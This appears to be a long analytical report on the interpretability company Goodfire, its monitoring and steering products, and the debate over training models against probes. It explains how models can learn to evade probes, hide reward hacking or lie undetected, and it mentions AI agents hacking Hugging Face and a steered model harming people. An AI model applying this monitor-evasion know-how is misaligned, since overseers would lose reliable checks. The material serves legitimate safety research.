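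*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites the study among those that link this awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores. A link like this can appear even if noticing the test has no effect on whether the model refuses. For example, a crude request for bomb instructions both looks like a test and is easy to refuse.

*Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models*, another LessWrong post, describes an attempt to separate the two. The researchers took eight open reasoning models, inserted remarks about being tested into their reasoning or deleted them, and let the models continue. The answers changed only slightly, which suggests that the remarks themselves have little effect. As the researchers acknowledged, the experiment provides little evidence about awareness that a model never writes down, which Anthropic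 had tried to reach by steering.

Aranguri and Bloom's study is useful safety research by a company that had been selling customization. But the study's basic measurement needed only the models' written reasoning and a judge, so Ember's catalogue of features would not have helped.

### Detection as a product

Customization and safety work are most alike in detection. A company that wants to keep customers' addresses away from outside providers and a lab that wants to stop cyberattacks both need a classifier that is inexpensive to run on every conversation. Probes suit both because they use activations the model has already computed. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* explains that using a second model of similar ability as a monitor could double the cost of each answer, while a probe adds almost nothing.

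The frontier labs have developed probes for this purpose. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) concentrates on cyber misuse, a difficult case because an attacker's request can look very much like a network defender's. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more computation. This cut the extra computation by a factor of 5.4 with similar resistance to attacks, and adding probes improved the system further.

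Goodfire's monitor on Baseten competes in this market. According to press figures, it caught 94 percent of bad sessions and wrongly flagged 8.7 percent of safe ones. Checking 1,500 sessions cost $51, compared with $233 for the more expensive alternative.

How good these figures are depends on how common bad sessions are. Suppose 100 sessions out of 10,000 are bad. The monitor would catch 94 of them but also flag about 861 safe ones, so only about one alert in ten would be correct. A business that blocked every flagged session would annoy many innocent customers. A sensible use of a cheap monitor would be to send flagged sessions to a better classifier, which would then need to check fewer than a tenth of all sessions.

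A determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 6 percent chance of getting past the monitor, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 71 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The operator could suspend accounts after a few alerts, but the attacker could also learn which wording works. A catch rate measured on a fixed set of sessions isn't enough to tell how well the monitor would do against such an attacker. The same catch rate would be more reassuring for finding agents that have accidentally gone wrong, because nobody is studying the monitor's weaknesses in that case.

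It is also unclear to what extent detection needs SAEs. Deng said on Latent Space that Goodfire first tried to detect hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data with classifiers built on SAE features. In many cases, probes on raw activations did better, though the filter for Rakuten was an exception.

However, in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), probes that used each SAE feature's highest value in a text outperformed probes on raw activations, in agreement with earlier work by Anthropic. The results may differ because of the data, the way each team combined values across tokens, or the quality of the SAEs. But if raw activations are often good enough, a supplier can sell monitoring without the catalogue of features that monitoring and customization were supposed to share.

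### Can harmless steering weaken refusals?

Turning up a cheerful persona could accidentally disturb a model's refusal of dangerous requests, because refusal depends on directions in the same activations. A business that makes this change probably assumes the model will still refuse. When Yang and colleagues compared steering methods, they checked for side effects that included weaker resistance to jailbreaks.

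Persona is also linked to harmful answers. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes research on an "Assistant Axis", a small set of directions that track how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant persona. Models drifted along it during emotionally charged conversations, and this drift was correlated with more harmful responses. The conversations caused the drift, so this doesn't show that a persona slider would have the same effect, though a slider that turns an assistant into a moody pirate does deliberately move the model away from its usual persona.

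The Sonnet 4.5 audit gives the most concrete warning. When Anthropic suppressed the "Fake or suspicious content" feature during simulated conversations, the model followed harmful instructions more often. In one scenario, it kept a mine at full production after learning that the runoff was poisoning people downstream. A retailer whose chatbot treated honest customers as fraudsters might well want to turn down a feature with that label, and this harmless request could make the model less safe.

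The random features suggest the opposite. None of the ten led to a misaligned action on the honeypots, while the most effective chosen directions did so in 8 or 9 percent of scenarios. Many harmless settings may therefore be fine at moderate strengths. But honeypots mainly test whether a model misbehaves when given an opportunity, and they are a poor substitute for asking a steered chatbot for something dangerous. A supplier would have to test refusals with each setting it recommends and with the combinations customers use, which would take up much of the time steering was supposed to save.

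### Ember's safeguards

*Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* describes the company's precautions against misuse of Ember. Before the release, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered what users sent to the model and what the model sent back. Safety researchers could email to request access to the removed features for study, and Goodfire would consider each request.

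These are reasonable measures for a public service, and the output filter is probably the most valuable because it can catch a harmful answer whatever setting produced it. Removing features is weaker because it takes a control away from the customer but leaves the direction in the model, so steering another feature can still push activations along it. It also relies on labels to identify harmful features, and one called "Fake or suspicious content" could easily seem harmless.

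The removals also show where customization and safety work conflict. Ordinary customers should not be able to turn up a feature for malicious behaviour, but that feature is one of the first a safety researcher would want to examine and turn down. Goodfire had to make its catalogue less useful for safety research to make it safer to sell, and then reopen part of it by hand.

In its post, Goodfire promised regular safety audits and said it worked with outside researchers to evaluate its safety measures. It mentioned a collaboration with Haize Labs, but described that work as using feature steering to find weaknesses in models, which is different from testing Ember's own filters. Goodfire did not name any outside organization that had checked the safeguards or give figures for how much harmful use they stopped.

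## Why did the move from steering outputs to steering training alarm critics?

Critics feared that using interpretability tools to train a model would ruin those tools as a check on the result. Feature steering carries little of this risk, because its effect ends when someone switches it off. Training changes the model's weights over many steps, each favouring whatever scores well. If a detector contributes to the score, the model can raise its score by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the detector misses.

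Goodfire's Tom McGrath set out the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026, the month of the company's funding round. He described ordinary training as guess-and-check, in which developers choose the data, train the model, test it, and change the data if they don't like the result. He wanted interpretability to show what a model was about to learn from each example, so that a developer could accept some of it and refuse the rest. Goodfire calls this intentional design. McGrath expected most of the early benefit to come in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, because by then the model has already formed most of its concepts.

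### Splitting up a training step

McGrath's example is a text in which someone does basic maths while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths, but it also learns to talk like a pirate all the time.

At each training step, the computer works out a gradient, which shows how small changes inside the model would change its error on the text. The gradient covers the activations as well as the weights, so it can be compared with the features of an SAE. Goodfire gave each feature a score:

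score of feature i = average over tokens of f_i × (d_i · g)

f_i and d_i are again the feature's value and direction, and g is the way training would push the activation at that token. A high score means the feature is active and training would strengthen it.

Suppose the text has only two tokens:

| Token | Maths feature: value | Maths feature: push | Pirate feature: value | Pirate feature: push |
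|---|---|---|---|---|
| "seven" | 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| "matey" | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.4 |

The maths feature scores (2 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.3, and the pirate feature scores (0 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.6. This text would teach the model both features, but the pirate feature more strongly.

Because the features have labels, a developer could ask in plain English for the model to learn the maths but not the pirate talk. McGrath imagined a language model making this choice for every example, guided by a written constitution, and called it "giving gradient descent a choice". His real decomposition also contained side lessons few people would have thought to look for, such as "encouraging and positive language" and transitional phrases beginning with "So". Knowing about these would help even a developer who only wanted to clean up the data.

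The list is only as good as the SAE and its labels, and McGrath himself called the method "somewhat hacky". He also told The Cognitive Revolution that a single feature can be too small a unit. If a model handles days of the week badly, correcting Monday and then waiting for Tuesday to come up in the data doesn't help much.

### Why deleting the pirate part fails

The obvious way to refuse the pirate lesson is to subtract it from the gradient:

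g' = g − (g · d)d

If d is the unit vector for the pirate direction, then g' has no component along d. But the training text is still full of pirate words, and the model still makes fewer errors if it predicts them. Many parts of the model can contribute to talking like a pirate, so if the trainer blocks one direction halfway through the network, training can strengthen something in a later layer instead. McGrath calls this kind of blocking "fighting the gradient" and expects it to fail.

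His alternative is to change what the model learns from the data. One existing method, inoculation prompting, uses training prompts that permit the behaviour the developer doesn't want the model to pick up. A model that is told to talk like a pirate during training is less likely to learn to talk that way all the time. Positive preventative steering does something similar with activations. It turns up an unwanted trait during training so that training does less to build the trait into the weights.

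Neither method picks items from the list of labelled parts, which was the essay's attractive idea. McGrath wrote that algorithms for doing so exist, but he didn't describe one. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said that Goodfire was holding back details partly for commercial reasons and partly in case the techniques turned out to be dangerous. He also acknowledged that the pirate problem has ordinary solutions, such as training on pairs of pirate and non-pirate answers, but claimed that intentional design has the advantage of needing no extra data.

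### The most forbidden technique

Zvi Mowshowitz named the objection in 2025. He argued that developers may train on a model's output but never on the tools that show how the model produced it, because developers use those tools to find out that the model is misbehaving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had made the same argument in 2022, saying that penalising the bad thoughts a detector finds leads partly to better thoughts and partly to bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes them both and thinks the argument is right about language models.

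*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) treats the problem as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. OpenAI had already seen this happen with a model's written reasoning, in an experiment that the host of The Cognitive Revolution raised with McGrath. OpenAI's researchers penalised the model for writing down plans to reward hack (get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test). Reward hacking fell at first but came back with more training, and the model no longer wrote about it.

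The same thing could happen with a probe. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and a deception probe reads only the first and flags deception when it is above 1. The later layers use both numbers, and the model's tendency to lie depends on their sum.

| | Activation when lying | Probe reading | Tendency to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training against the probe | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| After training against the probe | (0.2, 1.8) | 0.2 | 2 |

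The alarm has stopped, but the model lies as much as before. A new probe that reads the second number would still detect the lies. But if the trainer penalises that probe and each one that replaces it, the model could end up with lies at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and truths at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). No straight line separates the two groups, so no simple probe can tell them apart.

For this reason, *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a 2026 post that defends the research, treats retraining a probe every hundred steps as a bigger concern than training against one fixed probe. Regular retraining would probably make the method work better, but it also pressures the model to become hard to probe at all.

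### Running the probe on a frozen copy

Goodfire's main safeguard is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training writes text, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe reads the frozen copy's activations. In the example above, moving from (2, 0) to (0.2, 1.8) would then not improve the model's score, because the probe no longer reads that model's own activations.

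Goodfire also uses the probe's reading only as a reward. The alternative is to backpropagate through the probe, calculating exactly how each activation should change to lower the reading. McGrath called this "absolutely the dumbest thing you could possibly do", since the model can just shift its activations to one side. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the update is roughly:

change in weights ∝ (reward − average reward) × gradient of the log-probability of the text

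The reward makes the whole text more or less likely. It carries no information about which activation set off the probe.

The model can still find wording that the frozen copy misreads. Byrnes added a correction to his post on 13 February that describes this problem. A model might have two ways of deceiving people, only one of which triggers the probe, and if it happens to try the other, the reward will make it do so more often. With some invented numbers:

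| Strategy | Task reward | Probe penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie in a way the probe detects | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lie in a way the probe misses | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Tell the truth | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Here training favours the undetected lie. If telling the truth earned 0.95, training would favour the truth, even with the same probe and the same blind spot. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* makes the general point that a safeguard has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well, but if there is also an acceptable way, breaking it only has to be the less attractive option. This is the best argument for McGrath's rule about not fighting the gradient. It also means that success on one task may not carry over to another.

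### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's evidence comes from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a paper written entirely by people who worked at the company. They used reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations (made-up facts) in Google's Gemma 3 12B.

The researchers first had Gemma write long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the claims using web search. The researchers trained one probe to find factual claims in Gemma's activations and another to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma chose whether to keep, retract or correct it, and wrote a response. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, then ran on the frozen copy to score the response. The reward was this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and for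 staying on topic.

The probes made the method affordable. Scoring the first 300 training steps with them cost about $3,800 in computation, and the researchers estimated that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent, but most of that came from corrections made while the model was answering:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
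|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer improved what the model wrote next | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolved the false claims themselves | 13 |

Only the first of these remains if the probes are switched off. The original model, without reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of roughly 31 percent when it used the same monitor and inserted its own corrections into the answer. The 58 percent figure therefore describes the whole system fairly, but it is a poor measure of how training on probes changed the model.

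The smaller improvement looks real. The trained model made about 63 factual claims per answer, almost exactly as many as before, so it hadn't just learned to say less. None of its scores on ten standard tests moved by more than two points.

Critics care more about whether the probes still worked after training, and the answer differs between the two kinds of probe. The detection probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. Without corrections in the text, 88 percent of their alarms were right and they caught 61 percent of hallucinations. With corrections, the figures were 85 and 56 percent. But the reward never depended on these probes, so this result is weak evidence of what happens to a probe that a model trains against.

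The retraction and correction probes are a better test. The researchers used them to pick the best of 32 candidate responses, running them first on the original model's activations and then on the trained model's. The success rates were essentially the same. This was a single training run, and *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's blog post about the paper, called the result "only a first data point" for the idea that interpretability can still serve as a check after training.

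It is also a favourable case because a model can express uncertainty about a date, and in this setup bluffing brought no advantage. The researchers could also check the outcome using Gemini with web search, and nobody has an equivalent check for hidden motives. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more optimization might change the result. McGrath said the team stopped when pushing too hard made the model incoherent, so they never found out whether the probe would have failed later.

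### What other experiments found

The argument resumed in July 2026, after Goodfire showed Silico reproducing the hallucination method. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a research review written in response, argues against a blanket ban but describes results that support both sides.

The least favourable result comes from *RL-Obfuscation*, in which Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for producing harmful answers that got past a probe, and the models learned to do it. When the researchers ran identical answers through the original and trained models, about 30 percent of the evasion effect remained, so that share came from changed activations and the rest from changed wording. They hadn't backpropagated through the probe, so a plain reward can be enough to change activations in a way that hides bad behaviour. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model would have stopped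 the changed activations from increasing the reward, but not the changed wording.

Gupta and Jenner made evasion the goal, so their study is closer to an attack than to normal training. They also found that probes that judged one token at a time were easy to evade, while some that combined information from the whole answer resisted evasion. Goodfire's probes are of the second type.

A 2025 benchmark by Wong, Engels, Nanda and colleagues gave better results. They trained a model on programming problems and let it tamper with the function that graded it. A penalty based on a probe eliminated reward hacking in every run. The probe was only about 80 percent accurate, but the penalty did better than a monitor that was 90 percent accurate. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a minority of runs still showed signs of evasion. Here the model could also earn the reward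 by solving the problem, which fits the idea that evasion depends on what other ways a model has to earn reward.

*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found that a probe contributed little because the cheating was already visible in the model's output. The model mostly cheated in lazy and obvious ways. It almost never tried subtle ones, so training had little chance to reinforce them. That is reassuring about these tasks, but it also means that such experiments rarely produce the hidden deception that worries critics most.

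*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay from April 2026, tentatively favours using more proxies for good behaviour in training, and accepts that doing so partly encourages hidden misbehaviour. That seems a fair reading of the experiments so far. The resulting mix of good behaviour and hidden misbehaviour varies with the task, and nobody can yet predict it for a new one.

### Separate tools for training and testing

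Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that developers use interpretability as a test set, keeping it out of training and using it to examine the finished model. In Goodfire's essay, McGrath accepted that intentional design is in tension with this plan. He suggested training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another.

The division is practical. Training tools run on every example, so they have to use little compute, as SAEs do. A developer only has to test the finished model thoroughly once, so the testing tools can be slow and use more compute. For testing, McGrath suggested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model.

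Using one set of tools for training and another for testing works better when the two sets miss different things. Suppose a model has 1,000 bad habits, and the training tool and the testing tool would each detect 900 of them. Training removes the 900 that the first tool detects, leaving 100. If the tools' mistakes are independent, the second tool detects about 90 of those. If both tools miss the same habits, it detects none, and the model passes its final test with all 100 remaining.

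McGrath raised this problem himself. The most successful interpretability tools so far all share an assumption about how models represent concepts, and he wrote that this limits how different the tools can be. He put more hope in activation oracles because they can recognise more complicated patterns than an SAE can. He also said all the proposed solutions were hypothetical and would need extensive testing before being used in a frontier training run.

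*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* adopts a version of the rule from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, under which developers may train on some measures of good behaviour if they must, but keep very different ones for checking. This is more useful than a total ban, but it is hard to apply. Two measures can share blind spots, or training a model against one can make both worse, even if they started out different. Researchers have only begun to quantify either kind of overlap.

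A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argued that training on a model's activations may leave developers with nothing else to check. Developers who train on a model's answers can still check its written reasoning, and those who train on that reasoning can still check its activations, but there is no obvious next layer. The post's author replied that activations can be checked in many ways, and that breaking one check might leave the others intact. The author also doubted that interpretability was good enough yet to serve as a test set, which would mean developers have less to lose by training on activations.

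The same commenter expected AI companies to get the burden of proof backwards, adopting any technique that seemed to work unless somebody proved that it hid bad behaviour. The author thought frontier companies were unlikely to use these methods soon because adding them to existing training systems would be so inconvenient. Another commenter estimated that the change would take a few days. If that is right, the inconvenience would not be a reliable safeguard.

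### Byrnes's defence and its limits

Byrnes thinks training on interpretability can be done in a way that avoids the obvious failure, and that humans are an example. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see it. He takes this to mean that the brain's reward system responds to beliefs, much as Goodfire's reward responds to activations.

People don't usually respond by losing the ability to tell that their friends are suffering. Byrnes thinks this is because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs to fit the evidence and using rewards to change only desires. The reward therefore can't directly corrupt the beliefs it depends on. The reward can still go wrong indirectly, as in his example of the lie that the probe misses, and he doesn't claim that the approach would make a superintelligent system safe.

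This argument defends a research direction and doesn't cover what Goodfire did. Language models have no known division between belief weights and desire weights, and Byrnes still considers the straightforward version almost certainly a very bad idea for them. A commenter on his post suggested creating such a division with gradient routing, a method that sends different training updates to different parts of a network, but noted that nobody knows whether this could be done without making the model worse.

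McGrath's plan to choose among the labelled parts of a gradient faces a similar difficulty. Critics replied that choosing helps only if the trainer can identify and correctly interpret all the parts. Otherwise, selection pressure moves into the parts nobody understands. This could happen because SAEs leave part of a model's activations unexplained.

But the unwanted lesson won't necessarily end up in an unlabelled part. If the model has an easier way to do well, training will tend to favor it, as seems to have happened with hallucinations. The critics' reply is strongest where the data keeps rewarding what the trainer is trying to remove, as in the pirate example. It is also strong for deception, since lying can be rewarded and developers often can't check for it. On The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam advised against using these techniques to make a model less deceptive, at least for now, and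 McGrath said that nobody should yet use them to train a frontier model.

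## Has product pressure pulled suppliers away from safety work?

Product pressure has affected what interpretability suppliers work on, but there is little public evidence that it has pulled them away from safety. Goodfire is the best-documented case. It published little about safety in 2025 and much more in 2026, and in between it gave up customization work. Its publications don't show how its staff spent their time, though, and a supplier may never publish what it does for customers.

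### How customers could change a supplier's research

A supplier that raises venture capital eventually has to earn a lot of money. Most businesses want a model that performs better, costs less or has the right tone, and few will pay to find out whether it might deceive its developers. The supplier therefore assigns its researchers to what customers want, and they do safety work in the time left over. This can happen even if everyone at the company still cares about safety, because a researcher who spends a month improving a bank's chatbot can't spend that month studying deception.

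Goodfire could face strong pressure to sell products. If investors expect a company to be worth 20 times its annual revenue, Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation requires roughly $62.5 million a year. It could earn that from about 1,250 customers running Ember around the clock at its public limit, or from about 60 contracts worth $1 million each. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that the company's deals start in the seven figures. He listed life sciences, financial services and government among its markets, and said much of the work of adapting customers' models still used traditional training techniques.

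That last detail supports the incentive argument, since ordinary training work can pay well without adding much to safety research.

Goodfire has also pitched the commercial and safety uses together. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a page by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital on an interview with Eric Ho, mentions safety compliance, debugging, customization and removing nationalist biases from foreign-trained models. One platform might serve all of these uses, but a research team still has to choose which to work on first.

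### Ho's case for a company

Shortly before founding Goodfire, Ho argued in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (2023) that companies could make a big contribution to AI safety. He thought venture capital would fund safety work without relying on donors, and that companies would attract different people. He acknowledged that any one startup would probably fail.

Goodfire raised $207 million across its three announced rounds. By comparison, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes tens of millions of dollars going into the field after its first big breakthrough in 2023. A charity seems very unlikely to give one interpretability group as much as Goodfire's investors did.

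Eric Ho also expected the revenue to come from safety. He guessed, by analogy with finance and cybersecurity, that risk and compliance would make up a mid to high single-digit percentage of all AI spending, or roughly $5 billion to $9 billion of every $100 billion. His list of possible businesses included testing, auditing, monitoring and interpretability software.

He also worried about the plan's main weakness, the difficulty of finding a business that truly depends on safety research. One of his ideas was a company that automates a job, such as a recruiter's phone calls, and does safety research because the product needs it. He expected customers who bought monitoring to look mostly for mundane problems. He advised making money, as far as possible, in ways that fit the mission.

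Balsam gave a newer version of the argument on The Cognitive Revolution. He said that Goodfire finds out whether its techniques work by working with customers. Goodfire also sells monitors that read a model's activations, so training methods that made models impossible to monitor would make one of its products useless.

This gives Goodfire a good reason to protect the monitors that customers buy. A customer would probably notice if a filter for personal data stopped working. The incentive is much weaker for a monitor that detects hidden deception, which could fail for a long time without any customer complaining.

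*AI safety needs startups*, an essay on LessWrong, responds to the general worry that for-profit companies will drift from their safety goals. Its author knows of too few safety startups that have done so to call it a structural flaw, and thinks research and advocacy groups can drift too. The essay also cites estimates that spending on AI capabilities is about 250 times spending on safety. Because safety gets so little money, the author would rather look for approaches that could do a lot of good than ones merely unlikely to do harm.

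The small number of known failures is only mildly reassuring, because most of these companies are young and outsiders would rarely hear about a safety project that lost its staff.

### What Goodfire has published

Goodfire's research page lists 36 entries from September 2024 to 11 June 2026, and Goodfire's blog lists 13 posts from November 2024 to February 2026. Three later works extend the record to November 2026:

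- Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), a September study of probes that detect cheating.
- An October essay by Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, on understanding individual neurons.
- The November paper on training with internal signals, which Booth reported.

The table below groups 48 works by main subject, based on their titles and descriptions. It leaves out three items of company news (two funding rounds and a fellowship) and counts a paper and its summary as one work. Customization covers tools for adjusting a finished model's output. Science covers biology, medicine and materials. Safety covers finding, explaining or preventing misuse and unwanted behaviour, including hallucinations and leaks of personal data. Basic interpretability covers how networks learn and represent things, and methods for studying them.

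| Year | Customization | Science | Safety | Basic interpretability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2025 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 22 |
| 2026, to November | 0 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 22 |

The 2026 row is probably an undercount, since it has only three works from after 11 June. It also omits a September post by Ai2, the research institute behind the OLMo models, on how Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. That work may overlap with Goodfire's own posts from the spring.

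Safety work rose from 2 of 22 works to 10 of 22, but whether some of the ten count as safety work is debatable. Four of them are about shaping what a model learns: McGrath's essay on intentional design, the hallucination paper, a June post on predicting what a dataset will teach, and the November paper.

Goodfire's November paper shows why this work is hard to classify. Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. With ordinary training, the models learned to open the file almost every time, but adding a penalty based on a probe reduced the rate to nearly zero. On later chess problems, the model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99 percent of the time, while the model trained with it did so less than 1 percent of the time. The goal is clearly safety, but the method trains on the kind of signal that critics want to reserve for checking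 models.

A critic could therefore remove all four from the safety column, and might also remove the 2025 post about Rakuten's filter for personal data, since it describes a product for a customer. The number of safety works would still have risen, from 1 in 2025 to 6 in 2026.

Basic research also continued. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes how Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, an early language model. A bank or a retailer seems unlikely to ask for such research. In 2023, when Cammarata worked at OpenAI, he interpreted 1.7 percent of the model's neurons. After using modern AI tools, he now thinks that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this approach can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does.

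Goodfire has a commercial reason to publish its basic research. Ho told Booth that the more people do interpretability, the more will use the company's platform. Goodfire has still held back some details of intentional design.

### Why publications are a poor measure of staff time

Publications don't show how staff spent their time. One post may take a week and another a year, and months of work for a customer may produce no post. Some of Goodfire's entries also link to papers that its researchers may have written with outsiders.

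Santiago Aranguri wrote or co-wrote four of the ten safety works in 2026, including four of the six that remain under the stricter sorting. One productive researcher can therefore make a company look much more committed to a subject than it is.

The September study of reward hacking had a much larger team of 18 authors, six of them core contributors. One of the 18, Dron Hazra, was also first author of Goodfire's April paper on materials discovery. Researchers evidently move between subjects, so even a list of the researchers on each subject wouldn't show how much time they spent on it.

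Rising demand for safety products may have pulled Goodfire towards some of its safety work. The September study opens with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, and Goodfire began selling a monitor through Baseten the next month. But eight of the ten safety works came out before the hack, so the hack can't explain most of the increase in safety work.

### McGrath's exchange with a critic

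In February 2026, after Goodfire announced its $150 million funding round, people on LessWrong discussed whether the money was good for interpretability. One critic described Goodfire as a lab whose whole value proposition was to measure misalignment with interpretability and then train against the measurement, and guessed that this would make interpretability harder overall.

McGrath replied that he would endorse using such techniques in a frontier training run only with a strong solution to the train/test problem, so that developers could still check the finished model with tools that training hadn't made unreliable. He also committed Goodfire not to work on self-improving superintelligence, and was surprised that he needed to say so.

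The critic asked how Goodfire could keep that commitment while serving the leading AI companies, which had openly stated that they wanted to build such systems within two or three years. McGrath thought it highly unlikely that those companies would be among its main customers. From a purely commercial point of view he called them terrible customers, for three reasons:

- Each would want exclusive rights, so Goodfire would depend on a single buyer and the deal would have to be enormous.
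- A lab paying that much would have a strong incentive to develop the technology itself, since it is close to what the lab already does well.
- The best techniques would probably require major changes to a lab's training system, and Goodfire could hardly help with those without revealing its methods.

McGrath still wouldn't rule out working with them. Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring, which he considered almost certainly harmless, or modest techniques that help with alignment and improve capabilities only a little. If Goodfire found a training method it was confident in, the method would be useless unless somebody used it when it mattered. He acknowledged that he hadn't worked out how that would happen.

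His commercial reasons are plausible, but they could change with the market. A promise to refuse such customers would have been stronger evidence. He had a fair reason not to make one, since a safety technique would do little good if no leading developer were allowed to use it.

The critic found the answers moderately reassuring but raised two doubts. Rewarding a model based on interpretability signals might require changes only to post-training, which would make it easier for a lab to adopt than McGrath suggested. A frontier company could also buy Goodfire after a period of partnership, which would avoid most of the obstacles he had listed.

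### Non-disparagement agreements and departures

The critic also alleged that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret, that forbid criticising the company. McGrath declined to discuss the details but said that Goodfire no longer included them in its default paperwork. He accepted that this was a barrier to trusting the company and hoped its future conduct would help.

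His answer implies that the default paperwork once included such terms. It leaves open whether Goodfire released people who had already signed and whether it still uses the terms in special cases.

Staff departures are hard to use as evidence, because someone who has signed a non-disparagement agreement may be unable to explain why they left. Their silence doesn't show whether they were satisfied. People leave startups for many ordinary reasons, and only their own public statements could connect a departure to the company's direction.

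People also move in the other direction. In a separate LessWrong discussion, one commenter objected to an argument that Apollo Research was suspect because two of its co-founders later went to Goodfire. The commenter thought critics should judge organizations by their actions and strategies, which is the better test because a move between employers shows very little about either one's research.

### OpenAI becomes a partner

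SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reported that Goodfire planned to speed up its research through "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers". McGrath's comments in February 2026, ten months after the company's announcement, were less enthusiastic about frontier labs.

By the end of 2026 the relationship had become much closer. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand why OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, an OpenAI executive proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making another commercial arrangement. That price would have been over four times Goodfire's February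 valuation.

OpenAI and Goodfire didn't agree on a sale. Instead, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organizations that would work inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, look for the causes of unwanted behaviour and help with alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

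The critic was right that an acquisition was realistic. Goodfire's refusal suggests that it wasn't simply looking for a quick sale, but its managers reportedly had a commercial reason too, since they thought staying independent and selling to several AI developers could be worth more in the long run. In February McGrath had argued that labs would want exclusive deals and be terrible customers, so either the market or the company's view of it had changed within nine months.

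This doesn't break any commitment he made, because monitoring a training run fits the exception he had described. If OpenAI also used Goodfire's signals as training rewards for a frontier model, his condition about the train/test problem would apply. His promise about self-improving superintelligence is harder to interpret, because a tool that helps a lab understand its models can also help it build the next ones.

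The OpenAI work is safety work by any reasonable definition, even though a large company wants it, because it investigates why a model misbehaves during training. The risk is that OpenAI's priorities determine which misbehaviour Goodfire studies.

### Does Goodfire use interpretability for capabilities?

Safety researchers often criticise work that mainly improves AI models' capabilities, meaning what the models are able to do. Some critics put Goodfire's work in this category because the company wants to use interpretability to train models.

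One participant in the February discussion thought that training on interpretability was just one of Goodfire's interests and wasn't crucial to its profits, and McGrath confirmed this. The critic disagreed, pointing to the company's marketing and to McGrath's essay on intentional design. The critic had also heard from several people who had worked with Goodfire or knew people there well, and was fairly confident that such training was crucial to its sales pitches. The first participant read the essay as a research proposal, and had seen no work for a real customer that involved such training.

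Both accounts could have been accurate at the time, since a company can promote an idea to investors and customers before earning anything from it. But the critic's account now looks stronger, because two months later Goodfire released Silico, which can adjust models during training.

It is harder to decide whether this makes Goodfire a capabilities company, because the same result often helps both safety and capabilities. A model that makes up fewer facts is safer and more useful. Even some of Goodfire's basic research has improved performance. The Cognitive Revolution describes a study that separated the weights a model uses to memorize facts from those it uses to reason. Removing the memorization weights improved performance on some reasoning tasks.

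The safety-washing label would be most justified if Goodfire's tools made models more capable but no easier to check. Its work on evaluation awareness and rare failures doesn't fit that description, but a training product could if customers used it to improve performance and nobody tested whether monitors still worked afterwards.

### What happened at other suppliers

Goodfire was not the only supplier to change direction. The table compares it with six others, two of which, Transluce and Neuronpedia, are nonprofits.

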